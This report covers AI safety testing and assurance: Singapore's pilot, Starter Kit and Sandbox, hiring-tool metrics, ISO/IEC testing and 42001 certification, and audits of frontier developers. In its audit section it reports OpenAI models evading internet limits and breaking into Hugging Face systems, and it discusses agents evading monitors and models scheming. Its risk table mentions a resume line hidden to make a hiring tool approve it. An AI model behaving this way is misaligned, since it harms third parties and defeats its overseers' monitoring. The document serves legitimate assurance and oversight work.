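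The pilot provides little evidence about how safe AI applications are in general. The organisers did not ask to see the test results, so they could report how firms tested but not how many applications did well. The firms also volunteered, and were probably more careful than most. Lee Gang, whose company ELGO AI provides AI development services, says in IMDA's *Redefining AI Safety* (2026) that perhaps one provider in ten asks how to evaluate its product properly. One person's impression is weak evidence, but if he is roughly right, the firms in the pilot were an unusual minority.

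It is also unclear whether another tester would have reached the same conclusions. Most deployers worked with one firm, and the two firms that tested the airport's chatbot did different jobs. Participants asked for standards under which two testers examining the same system would get the same result, but the pilot did not check whether two testers would agree.

### The Starter Kit

IMDA used the experience to write guidance. The May 2025 draft covered four risks. After more than 60 companies commented, IMDA published version 1.0, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), which added a fifth risk, bias in decision-making. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind most chatbots.) The table shows how the five risks apply to the hiring tool.

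| Risk | Test of the tool's output | Test of a component |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Compare the tool's summary with the résumé | Check that the search function finds the right job requirements |
| Bias in decision-making | Compare pass rates between groups, or change only the name on a résumé | Test the underlying model and the standing instructions |
| Undesirable content | Try to provoke abusive or discriminatory remarks | Test the filters on questions and answers |
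| Data leakage | Try to obtain another applicant's details | Try to extract the standing instructions |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Hide a line in a résumé telling the tool to approve it | Check whether the input filter catches the line |

The company first identifies the risks that matter for its application and sets a threshold for each. It then tests the output of the whole application, followed by the components, which testers can examine in isolation or switch off to see what changes. Finally, it compares the results with the thresholds and decides what to fix. IMDA suggests at least 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one, with more effort on unusual cases where the stakes are high.

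IMDA rejects a universal pass mark, because a medical application needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry service. Each organisation has to set its own, preferably before testing, so that it does not change the mark after seeing the scores. For the most serious harms, IMDA recommends "hard gates", such as requiring that an application never produce known kinds of illegal content during a benchmark test. In other cases, a company can compare its application with human performance, a rival product, an earlier version or the model it is built on.

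Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and by default requires 95% of answers to be safe. If an agency ran all the prompts, its chatbot could give 80 unsafe answers and still pass, although even one failure on a high-stakes matter should be investigated. The rationale for this threshold is that most users will not try very hard to attack a government chatbot.

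IMDA recommends public benchmarks for some risks and is building others for Singapore and South-East Asia. It recommends none for biased decisions, because the definition of fairness depends on the use. The kit is voluntary best practice, and IMDA calls it a first step towards codifying standards.

### Two more hiring tools

The pilot became permanent in July 2025 as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. According to the OECD's entry *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), it matches companies with testers for up to three months, and each project ends in a published case study. Participants do not receive regulatory approval. By May 2026, the pilot and Sandbox together had tested 30 applications from 14 sectors. In *Singapore AI sandbox highlights shift toward deployment-level governance*, Galvez (2026) interprets the projects as a sign that businesses are paying more attention to how AI behaves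 in use. Thirty applications from companies that volunteered are weak evidence of a general shift, but they show that such testing is feasible in quite different industries.

Methods can differ widely even within one country's programme, as two of the Sandbox's hiring products show. AI Verify Foundation's *SAVOS, the Agentic AI Hiring Ally* describes a product from the Singapore recruitment platform impress.ai that scores résumés and interviews candidates by chat without a person supervising. Asenion, which by then included Fairly AI, tested the product. It treated bias as a pass-or-fail requirement and calculated impact ratios by race and gender, as in the pilot. It ran one audit to meet New York's requirements and another with synthetic résumés that matched Singapore's population. Two countries could therefore agree on how to calculate impact ratios but still need different test data.

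When Asenion attacked the chat interviewer, it stopped at the first success and rated the risk as high. If the attacks kept failing, Asenion continued until it could be 95% confident that no more than 1% of attacks would work. That takes about 300 failures in a row, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. The two companies spent about 220 hours on the project.

JobStreet, an online jobs marketplace, has a feature that tells job seekers how well they fit a vacancy. AI Verify Foundation's *Job Matching with Personalised Insights* reports that the tester, AIDX, made about 5,000 fictitious profiles for the bias tests, including copies that differed in race, gender, language, education or previous employer. AIDX then used a language model to rate how much the advice changed between copies. It did not test for bias by age, marital status or disability. The work took 40 working days for AIDX and four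 for JobStreet's parent company.

Each method suits its product. JobStreet's feature writes advice and does not select anyone, so it has no pass rates from which to calculate an impact ratio. But an impact ratio and a language model's score for changes in wording measure different things, so a reader of the two case studies could not tell which product treats people more equally.

### Testing the whole system

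Singapore's AI safety institute defended this attention to context in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?*, the essay it wrote for the Network in July 2026. The institute pointed out that a good model does not guarantee a good application, and that the same weakness has different consequences in different products. A model that makes things up might invent a historical fact. A customer-service chatbot with the same weakness might invent a refund policy, and an agent with access to the payment system might pay the wrong refund.

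The institute wants testers to use an application the way its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory of earlier conversations, but in an isolated environment where mistakes cannot affect real accounts. They should examine how an agent reached its result and whether it accurately reported what it did. If the agent follows a fixed procedure, testers can check each step in order. An agent that chooses its own steps may do something unexpected and still complete the task, so testers should check the outcome instead, such as whether it updated the right file.

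This makes a test more informative about one product but less useful for comparing products. Singapore AISI lists comparability among its open questions and calls for shared reporting standards that do not oversimplify the context.

### Which hiring tool is better?

IMDA and the institute both use hiring to explain why the choice of metric depends on context. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a firm and 100 of them are suitable. The firm tries two tools.

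| | Tool A | Tool B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants flagged for interview | 150 | 70 |
| Suitable applicants flagged | 90 | 63 |
| Unsuitable applicants flagged | 60 | 7 |
| Suitable applicants missed | 10 | 37 |
| Precision | 60% | 90% |
| Recall | 90% | 63% |

Precision is the share of flagged applicants who are suitable, which for Tool A is 90/150. Recall is the share of suitable applicants whom the tool flags, which for Tool A is 90/100. A hospital short of nurses would probably prefer Tool A, because it finds 27 more suitable people. A small firm with one vacancy and little time for interviews would prefer Tool B.

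The choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is for the employer. Tool A flags 53 more unsuitable people than Tool B and misses 27 fewer suitable ones. It is the better tool if missing a suitable applicant is more than 53/27, or about two, times as bad as interviewing an unsuitable one. Testers sometimes combine precision and recall into their harmonic mean, called F1. Tool A scores 0.72 and Tool B 0.74, so a buyer who saw only F1 would think the tools nearly equal and lean towards Tool B, regardless of which mistake matters more for the vacancy.

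A pass mark would be no more helpful. Tool A would fail a standard that required 80% precision, Tool B would fail one that required 80% recall, and no employer could buy either tool if the standard required both. Agreeing on a test procedure would be much easier. A standard could specify how many applications to test and who decides which applicants are suitable. It could also require vendors to report both precision and recall, with separate figures for different groups. Suppose 20 of the 100 suitable applicants are over 50, and the ten that Tool A misses are all in this group. Its recall would be 90% overall but 50% for applicants over 50.

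### The case for comparable grades

If every employer sets its own bar, however, buyers may have little to go on except what vendors tell them. Hallensleben (2025), in *AI Solutions Quality Index (ASQI)*, compares them to a car buyer whose dealer will not say how fast the car goes and asks to be trusted. Partnership on AI and Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* adds that car buyers can look up crash ratings and stopping distances from independent tests, while AI buyers often get a benchmark score that may not cover the whole product. Tests designed for a single application are expensive, so the small organisations that would be hurt most by a failure are also the least able to check for one. JobStreet's parent company is a large business, but few small employers could pay for the 40 days of a tester's time spent in the Sandbox.

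The proposed remedy is the AI Solutions Quality Index, or ASQI. It uses about two dozen indicators with five levels each and links them to automated tests, according to Resaro's *New whitepaper released*. Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance* adds that the indicators depend on the use case. Resaro, which developed the index, sells AI testing and tested two of the pilot's applications. When Hallensleben made the case for the index, he was Resaro's chief trust officer and also chaired the European committee that drafts AI standards. Resaro would benefit if buyers asked for ASQI grades. Its diagnosis may still be right, but an outside body should check whether the grades predict how products perform.

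Grading on five levels has an advantage over pass or fail because it separates measuring a tool's performance from deciding whether it is good enough. Tool A could receive a high grade for recall and a middling one for precision, and the hospital and the small firm could agree on those grades but require different levels. Someone would still have to decide where one level ends and the next begins.

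It is harder to make a grade valid across employers. Tool A wrongly flags 60 of the 900 unsuitable applicants, or 6.7%. With the same error rates at a firm where only 20 of 1,000 applicants are suitable, it would find 18 of them and wrongly flag about 65 others, so its precision would fall from 60% to 22%. A comparable grade would have to be based on an agreed mix of applicants, as a car's fuel consumption rating is based on an agreed driving cycle, and employers with a different mix would need to adjust the grade.

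MLCommons is also working on common measures. Its *AILuminate Global Assurance* (2026) announces a programme for evaluating the reliability of AI, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. IMDA has refused to set a universal pass mark, but Singapore's Moonshot software already gives an overall grade from A to E on tests from the Starter Kit, as AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains.

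### Accrediting the testers

Singapore has moved faster on accrediting testing firms than on grading applications. After pilot participants asked for accreditation, the digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced in May 2026 that the AI Tester Accreditation Programme would launch in the third quarter. *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (Roy Choudhury, 2026) reports that the AI Verify Foundation will assess firms' technical ability and list those that qualify. An employer could then choose a competent firm without judging its methods. But two accredited firms might still use different measures of bias, as Asenion and AIDX did, unless the programme prescribes a method.

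Accreditation will have little effect if few companies want outside tests. Partnership on AI's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* says demand is currently low because of unclear regulation, worries about exposing company secrets, and limited awareness of the risks and of what testers can offer. When Partnership on AI asked workshop participants what would help most, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation. An employer in Singapore may still test its hiring tool to reassure customers or avoid a scandal, but the Starter Kit does not require this, and a Sandbox project will not give the employer legal clearance.

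## ISO standards and certificates

Singapore's Starter Kit is government advice that other countries don't have to follow. Singapore has also proposed a testing standard to SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on artificial intelligence, where other countries can amend the text and vote on it.

### How SC 42 makes a standard

SC 42 dates from 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, and America's ANSI runs the secretariat, according to ISO. Organisations with liaison status, including the European Commission, the OECD, Consumers International and MLCommons, can contribute but not vote. SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems* reported that the committee's April 2026 meeting would bring together more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts, from countries including the United States, China, Britain, Japan, Germany, France and South Korea.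 China does not belong to the Network of government institutes, but in SC 42 it works on the same texts as the United States.

For a full international standard, the members first study a committee draft and try to reach consensus. ISO (2025) explains in its December bulletin that the text then becomes a draft international standard, which needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote, and that a further vote confirms the final draft. If 35 countries voted, nine objections would stop a draft. The United States and China together could not block one, but the 75% threshold favours wording that few countries dislike.

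ISO standards take years to develop. AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC NP TS 12831* records a project on testing AI systems that was at the pre-draft stage in January 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A later draft, in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), has a scope identical to that project's, so the draft is almost certainly the same work under a new number. National bodies voted on the ISO (2025) final draft from June to August 2025, and the document came out that November, nearly four years after the earlier record. It is only a technical specification, which ISO uses for fields still in development.

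### The testing standards

That document, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, is part of a series on testing AI. ISO (2025) describes it as 34 pages on how to apply an existing series of software-testing standards to AI systems. Testers choose their techniques based on the system's risks.

The more specialised parts are at different stages.

| Part of 42119 | Subject | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published in November 2025 |
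| 3 | Verification and validation, including formal methods and simulation | Second final draft, 2026 |
| 7 | Red teaming | Approved project, still unpublished in August 2026 |
| 8 | Quality of generative AI that answers text prompts with text | Approved project with a working-group draft, June 2026 |

ANSI's *ISO/IEC FDIS DTS 42119-3.2:2026* (2026) gives the status of Part 3. Work on Part 7 began in April 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the German standards body DIN. Part 7 will cover how to identify risks and lines of attack, and how to plan and carry out an exercise, according to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a page from the Serbian standards body ISS.

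Part 8, which Singapore proposed, would be the most useful for the hiring tool. It will cover benchmarking, red teaming, and how to interpret and document the results. ISO lists Part 7 among the "existing standards" on which Part 8 builds, but Part 7 is also unfinished, so a delay to it could hold up Part 8. Part 8's title limits it to systems that take in and produce text, so it would fit a tool that reads résumés and writes summaries better than one that interviews applicants by video.

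### What a 42001 certificate covers

The certificate that AI companies advertise is for ISO/IEC 42001, which is largely separate from these testing documents. SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 as the first international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, procedures and records an organisation uses to control its AI.

According to *CEDAR-42001* (2026), the mandatory clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 cover the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. An annex adds 38 controls. Their topics include impact assessments, data, the system life cycle and relations with suppliers, according to *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Explained*, a guide from the software vendor Snowflake. The organisation must write a Statement of Applicability listing which controls apply and why.

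The vendor of the hiring tool would have to name the managers responsible for the tool, assess its risks and possible effects on applicants, and keep records of the data and tests behind it. The vendor would also have to decide what to tell employers and how to deal with the developer of the underlying model. An auditor then reads the documents, interviews staff and checks whether the vendor follows its own procedures. The auditor records any failure to meet a requirement as a nonconformity.

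A certificate typically lasts three years, with annual surveillance audits, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its certificate in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. The certificate covered four named services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models. If the hiring vendor built its product on Bedrock, Amazon's certificate would not cover the vendor's prompts, cut-off scores or bias tests.

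Even a certificate in the vendor's own name would be limited evidence about the tool. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the certificate covers an audited process for finding and treating AI risks, not the safety, lawfulness or fairness of any particular system. Suppose the vendor's procedures require a bias test whenever it changes the underlying model. If the vendor skipped the test, the auditor should record a nonconformity. If it ran the test, found that Black applicants passed 85% as often as white applicants, and accepted the gap under criteria it had set in advance, it could keep its certificate. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* notes that 42001 leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law.

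The testing requirements are similarly open. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that ISO 42001 does not mention hallucinations. The closest control directs organisations to define and document how they verify and validate their systems, but it does not prescribe a method. A vendor might satisfy it by checking either 50 summaries or 5,000.

One advantage of this openness is that a certificate for the vendor's procedures can remain valid when the model changes. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), warns that annual certificates quickly become outdated because developers now update models weekly. Good procedures would require a new test when an update might have changed how the tool treats applicants, but an employer would have to ask for the result because the certificate does not contain it.

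*CEDAR-42001* suggests combining the two kinds of evidence by keeping the auditor's verdict on each 42001 requirement and adding a separate assessment of the AI system beside it. The proposal is for AI that controls physical machinery, but an employer could likewise ask a vendor of hiring software for both its certificate and the results of an outside bias test.

Another option is to write acceptable levels of risk into the standards. *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) argues that standards should set these levels by comparing AI with real alternatives instead of with zero risk, and that the levels will probably differ between industries. For the hiring tool, the comparison would be with the firm's own recruiters. That seems fairer than demanding a perfect tool, but it would also require measuring the recruiters' bias, and a firm with very biased recruiters would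 face an easier test.

### Who certifies, and how many certificates there are

Private certification bodies, not ISO, inspect companies and issue certificates. National accreditation bodies assess the certification bodies' competence. ISO/IEC 42006 contains the specific rules for certifying to ISO/IEC 42001. According to iTeh Standards (2025), it adds to the general requirements for certifiers of management systems and can serve as the basis for accreditation.

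Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) points out that ISO published 42006, which sets requirements for bodies that certify companies against 42001, in July 2025, about nineteen months after 42001 itself. Companies could buy certificates throughout that time, and the American accreditation body ANAB approved its first 42001 certifier in September 2024 under earlier, more general requirements. Certificates from that period have some value, but the checks behind them were less specific to AI.

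Tesseract Academy, a consultancy, sells checks of such claims, so it gains if buyers worry about them. Still, it sensibly advises buyers to ask for the certificate number, the date the certifier was accredited for 42001 in particular, and the Statement of Applicability or at least a list of the controls the company excluded.

CEPA, a think tank that works on relations between Europe and the United States, reported in August 2026 that AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM held ISO 42001 certificates. It called the standard "AI's first global trust mark" but warned that small vendors may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors.

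There is no reliable figure for total uptake of ISO/IEC 42001. *LAAF* (2026) calls the evidence on adoption thin because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025. Tesseract Academy found that users of the global certificate database cannot list certificates by certifier. It also found that Britain's public accreditation register did not mention 42001 nine months after the certifier BSI announced its British accreditation for the standard. According to DAkkS's *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*, German certifiers do not have to upload their certificates to the global database, so a count from it could miss many.

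### Formal standards and frontier developers

OpenAI and Anthropic can hold the same certificate as a small vendor of hiring software because ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI. For the most serious dangers, frontier developers rely on the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul to publish. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an Oxford research group, compares five of these frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, with international standards for managing risk. It leaves out 42001 and concentrates on the general standard ISO 31000, its AI counterpart ISO/IEC 23894, and standards on product safety and medical devices.

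Ziosi and colleagues found that the standards define risk and explain how to identify it more thoroughly than developers' frameworks do. The standards describe a process for identifying risks, including unfamiliar ones, while the frameworks mostly start from a fixed list, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The standards also tie decisions to the likelihood and severity of harm. In aviation, for example, catastrophic failures must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Developers usually define a threshold by describing a dangerous capability, and seldom explain how a test result relates to the probability of harm. The researchers could not tell whether the same tier represents the same level of risk for different dangers, even within one company.

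Developers might reply that they have nothing like the failure data that exists for aircraft. Any estimate of the chance that a chatbot helps someone make a weapon would depend heavily on guesses about who is trying and what else they need. But if developers had to write those guesses down, outsiders could dispute them, which may be more useful than the estimate itself.

The frameworks were stronger than the AI risk standards on the practical details of frontier AI. Some companies run quick tests for early signs of a dangerous capability and investigate further only if they find them. Google gives a model extra tools during testing to estimate what other people could build with it. The frameworks also provide for staged releases and filters against misuse, which the AI risk standards rarely cover, and some provide for outside testing. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 do not explicitly address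 serious incident reporting.

Part of the mismatch arises because, under the standards, an organisation starts with a system's intended purpose and setting, which is easy for a hiring tool but hard for a general-purpose model. The standards are also abstract, and ISO reviews them only every five years. Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the structure of the standards with the specific tests and safeguards of the frameworks. They looked at the frameworks as they stood in 2025, so some of the gaps they found in individual companies' documents may have closed since.

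However, a standard that is slow to develop can leave some technical details to other documents. A short, stable standard could require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities and refer to a separate document that describes the method and that experts could revise more often. ISO standards already build on other documents, as 42119-2 does with the software-testing series. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recommends technical reports, research before formal standardisation, and a hybrid process in which experts repeatedly revise open drafts before members ratify them. It cites the internet's TCP/IP protocols, which were developed through a fast, open process and overtook OSI, which was developed through a more rigid one.

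It is difficult to decide who should control the faster document. If a standard refers to a particular edition of the Network's testing guidance, the method will become outdated along with the standard. If it refers to whatever edition is current, SC 42's members will have approved requirements they have not seen. China would have a vote on the standard but not on the Network's guidance, so it might object. Members could vote on each new edition, but this would bring back some of the delay. Members would probably accept a fast document more readily if it covered only methods, such as how to log a test, and left the level of acceptable risk to the slower process.

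### Crosswalks and mutual recognition

Companies that face several frameworks often use a crosswalk, a table that maps the requirements of one framework to those of another. NIST publishes a crosswalk between ISO/IEC 42001 and its own voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. An American hiring vendor that already follows NIST's framework can use the table to find records it could show a 42001 auditor.

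Tesseract Academy counted 281 links in this crosswalk. Of these, 79 lead to 42001's mandatory clauses and 202 to an annex of guidance. None leads to the 38 controls that a company must address in its Statement of Applicability, but a reader can usually work out which control a link corresponds to because the guidance is numbered to match the controls. NIST mapped the final draft of 42001 rather than the published edition, so a careful vendor would have to check each link against the current text.

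Even a better crosswalk would not amount to mutual recognition, because it helps a vendor reuse its work but does not oblige an auditor or a regulator to accept the result. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives an example from cybersecurity, where a company that meets an ISO/IEC standard for international markets and a separate European one for the AI Act has to work out the overlap itself, "without authoritative validation". A 42001 certificate also does not create a presumption of compliance with the Act, because only a harmonised European standard can do that. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that some of the European drafts adapt ISO/IEC texts, so a certified company will already have done much of the work.

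ISO/IEC 42001 sets a common standard for AI management systems and ISO/IEC 42006 sets common rules for their certifiers, but acceptance of certificates across borders is less settled than it is for household appliances such as kettles. BSI (2026) announced in March that it had become the first certifier with American, British and Dutch accreditation for 42001. BSI evidently thought one accreditation was not enough, but this does not prove that any of the three countries rejects the others' accreditation, since customers may prefer an accreditation body they know.

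Tests of AI systems are further from mutual recognition than management audits are, partly because testers do not share a vocabulary. ITU's report notes that its own terms for risk, control and evidence overlap only partly with those of ISO, NIST and others, which makes results hard to compare. The report suggests mapping the existing terms into one open glossary and asking the standards bodies to check it. ITU could work on this with ISO and the IEC through its existing liaison status with SC 42. The report also proposes that ITU bring governments, companies and researchers together to train testers, promote good methods and build institutions for testing.

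These are proposals, not yet a joint testing scheme. The report also describes an initiative by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI to connect academic, corporate and national laboratories under a common protocol, so that a test done in Nairobi would count equally in New York. A glossary would help laboratories in the two cities understand each other's reports, but would not oblige a New York regulator to accept the Nairobi result.

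## Auditing frontier developers

An ISO 42001 certificate shows that a frontier developer has procedures for managing AI, but not whether those procedures would prevent the release or theft of a dangerous model. Testing the model does not show this either.

Developers already test their models for dangerous abilities. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum (an industry group that OpenAI helped found), describes three common approaches. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a developer can compare the model's scores with those of an older model it has already judged safe. It can test for one skill that experts think novices lack, such as carrying out laboratory procedures. Or it can run an uplift study in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps.

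If the simulation shows that the model helps novices, the danger to the public depends largely on the company. An auditor would want to know whether its filters block such requests, whether anyone reads the alerts, and whether a thief could run a stolen copy without the filters. The Forum's report does not cover safeguards or outside assessment.

A model can also do harm before its release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI models got around limits on internet access during internal testing and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the finished model just before its release could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo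 has a commercial interest because it sells evaluations, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

Auditors also need a standard to audit against, and the obvious candidate is the company's own safety framework. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. But people can disagree about what a framework requires. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a dispute over whether OpenAI had released a model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics thought the wording was clear. No independent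 body could settle the question before the model's release, and further testing of the model would not have settled it.

### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a system for auditing frontier developers as whole companies. They are concerned that an auditor's findings about one part of a company may not hold for the rest. A developer keeps many versions of its models, so an auditor might examine the well-behaved public version while staff use a riskier one with more permissions. Security might be strong around the product customers use but weak around the computers that store the model weights.

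The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. The cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | Example of a finding | What the auditor could miss | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents; key staff | No evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | $300,000–600,000 |
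| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training logs; records of computer use; staff in several departments | The company's own tests gave the results it reported, and it followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; any decision or process, as it happens | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
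| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware; sites, at short notice | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At the two lower levels, the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests, reads its records of decisions and checks that the model being audited is the one customers use. These checks can expose carelessness or selective reporting of good results, but probably not a secret training run.

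AAL-4 draws on arms control, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need AAL-4 to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China. In January they considered AAL-4 infeasible and thought AAL-3 would be very difficult. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

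Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo, which could gain business if developers adopted the proposal. These contributors were nevertheless frank about their field's weaknesses, comparing the field with their goal in nine respects.

| | Practice in January 2026 | Goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting | Sparse and inconsistent; details depend on the contract | Standard public reports that justify any redactions |
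| Access | Mostly what any user has, with a few deeper pilots | Similar to that of a trusted engineer at the company |
| Rigour | A fraction of the effort of the best internal teams | At least equal to other safety-critical industries |
| Standardisation | Early proposals and one-off contracts | Clear professional norms |
| Monitoring | Single snapshots | Continuous checks, with findings downgraded when systems change |
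| Scope | Mainly the abilities of models | The whole organisation |
| Scale | A few developers that volunteer | All frontier developers |
| Independence | Evaluators depend on companies' goodwill | Access and income are secure whatever the findings |
| Maturity of the field | A few specialist organisations and government agencies | An established mix of private and public auditors |

Progress since then has been uneven. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and then received only four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, says that at least 20 are often necessary. Reporting has improved even where access has not. The public knows about the four days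 because SecureBio filled in AEF-1's disclosure form.

### Assessors inside the company

Access has improved most through embedded assessments, in which outside assessors work within a developer's organization, usually in its offices, and have much the same access to systems, documents and staff as an employee. Charnock and colleagues compare these assessments with inspections of nuclear plants, banks and meat producers. Working on site can also be safer for the developer, because the developer can supervise the assessors and stop them from taking sensitive material away.

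METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

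These visits do not fit neatly into the four levels. The assessor at Anthropic had deeper access than an AAL-1 auditor normally would, but only to a small part of the company for three weeks. The assessor could say a lot about those monitoring systems but very little about other matters, such as how Anthropic decides to release a model.

Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessors to start with three subjects: how the company monitors its internal agents, what stops those agents from doing harm, and whether the models themselves behave as intended. Monitoring is an example of why assessors need access to the whole company. Suppose a monitor covers 80% of agents' activity and flags 90% of the harmful actions it sees, and staff properly investigate 75% of the flags. If harmful actions are spread evenly, the company deals with 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.75, or 54%, of the harmful actions. An outsider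 who tested only the monitor's accuracy would report 90%. The true figure could be lower than 54% if an agent knew which activity the monitor did not cover.

Companies and assessors also have to agree on how assessors will gather information, how long they will stay, when they can come, what contract will govern the work, what they can publish and whom they can alert. Charnock and colleagues recommend:

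- continuous assessment, with extra investigations after serious incidents
- a detailed public report at least every three months
- a narrow right for the company to redact sensitive information, with the assessor telling readers if a redaction affects the conclusions
- a named senior employee who must respond to the findings, with serious disputes going to the board

They would eventually send the worst unresolved problems to a government body.

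The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised embedded assessments in September 2026. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors and the planned investigations, but argued that the agreements did not give assessors the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the voluntary pledge that AI companies made at the White House. Mowshowitz hopes that this first phase will lead to the fuller version Altman promised.

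Access is only useful if assessors know what they are trying to find out. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. For example, if a developer claimed that its monitors covered every internal agent, an assessor could look for an unmonitored one. Finding one would disprove the claim. A search that found none would support the claim without proving it, and the evidence would be stronger the more thoroughly the assessor had been able to search.

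### METR's review of Anthropic

METR has also reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Brundage and colleagues, METR considered the company's methods, test results, descriptions of safeguards and information about how the models were being used. They count the review among the first AAL-1 audits, which by their definition means METR had to rely heavily on what Anthropic told it and could say little about the company as a whole.

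In an analysis based partly on the unredacted version of a safety document, METR also told the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Outsiders cannot check this judgement because they cannot see the missing material. A reasonable redaction can also hide something important. For example, a company has good reason not to publish a gap in its monitoring that an attacker could use, but knowing about the gap might change a reader's view of the risk. Charnock and colleagues' rule that assessors should say whether a redaction affects the conclusions would deal with this second problem.

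Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to explain the reasoning behind each conclusion. Suppose an auditor agreed with a company that its models posed little risk. If the reason was good safeguards, those safeguards might still work on the next model. But if the models were just not yet capable of much harm, the conclusion would be little guide to the next model's risk, because developers are trying to make each model more capable than the last.

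### What a scorecard can tell

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. The Institute's reviewers compare the companies, note what each has improved and recommend changes. Brundage and colleagues list the index among several scorecards that assess companies' published safety frameworks and have so far used little non-public information.

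The Future of Life Institute's latest index, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), finds that developers' frameworks have become more complete but have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who makes decisions. The index credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework, solid tests of whether its models scheme against their developers, and a commitment to outside audits.

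The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), shows more clearly how the reviewers reach their judgements. Meta was the only company whose thresholds referred to real outcomes, but the reviewers thought it would act too late, and they could not tell who would decide. xAI had numerical thresholds, but they covered few risks, and the company did not explain what would happen if a model crossed one. The reviewers described outside evaluations across the industry as "far from independent".

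A good grade and a critical audit of the same company can both be correct because they measure different things. The Index praised Anthropic's tests for scheming in the same year that METR's assessor found previously unknown weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. The Index compared Anthropic's published practices with those of its competitors, and a company can do better than all its competitors without doing enough. METR examined whether particular systems inside the company worked, which the public could not check.

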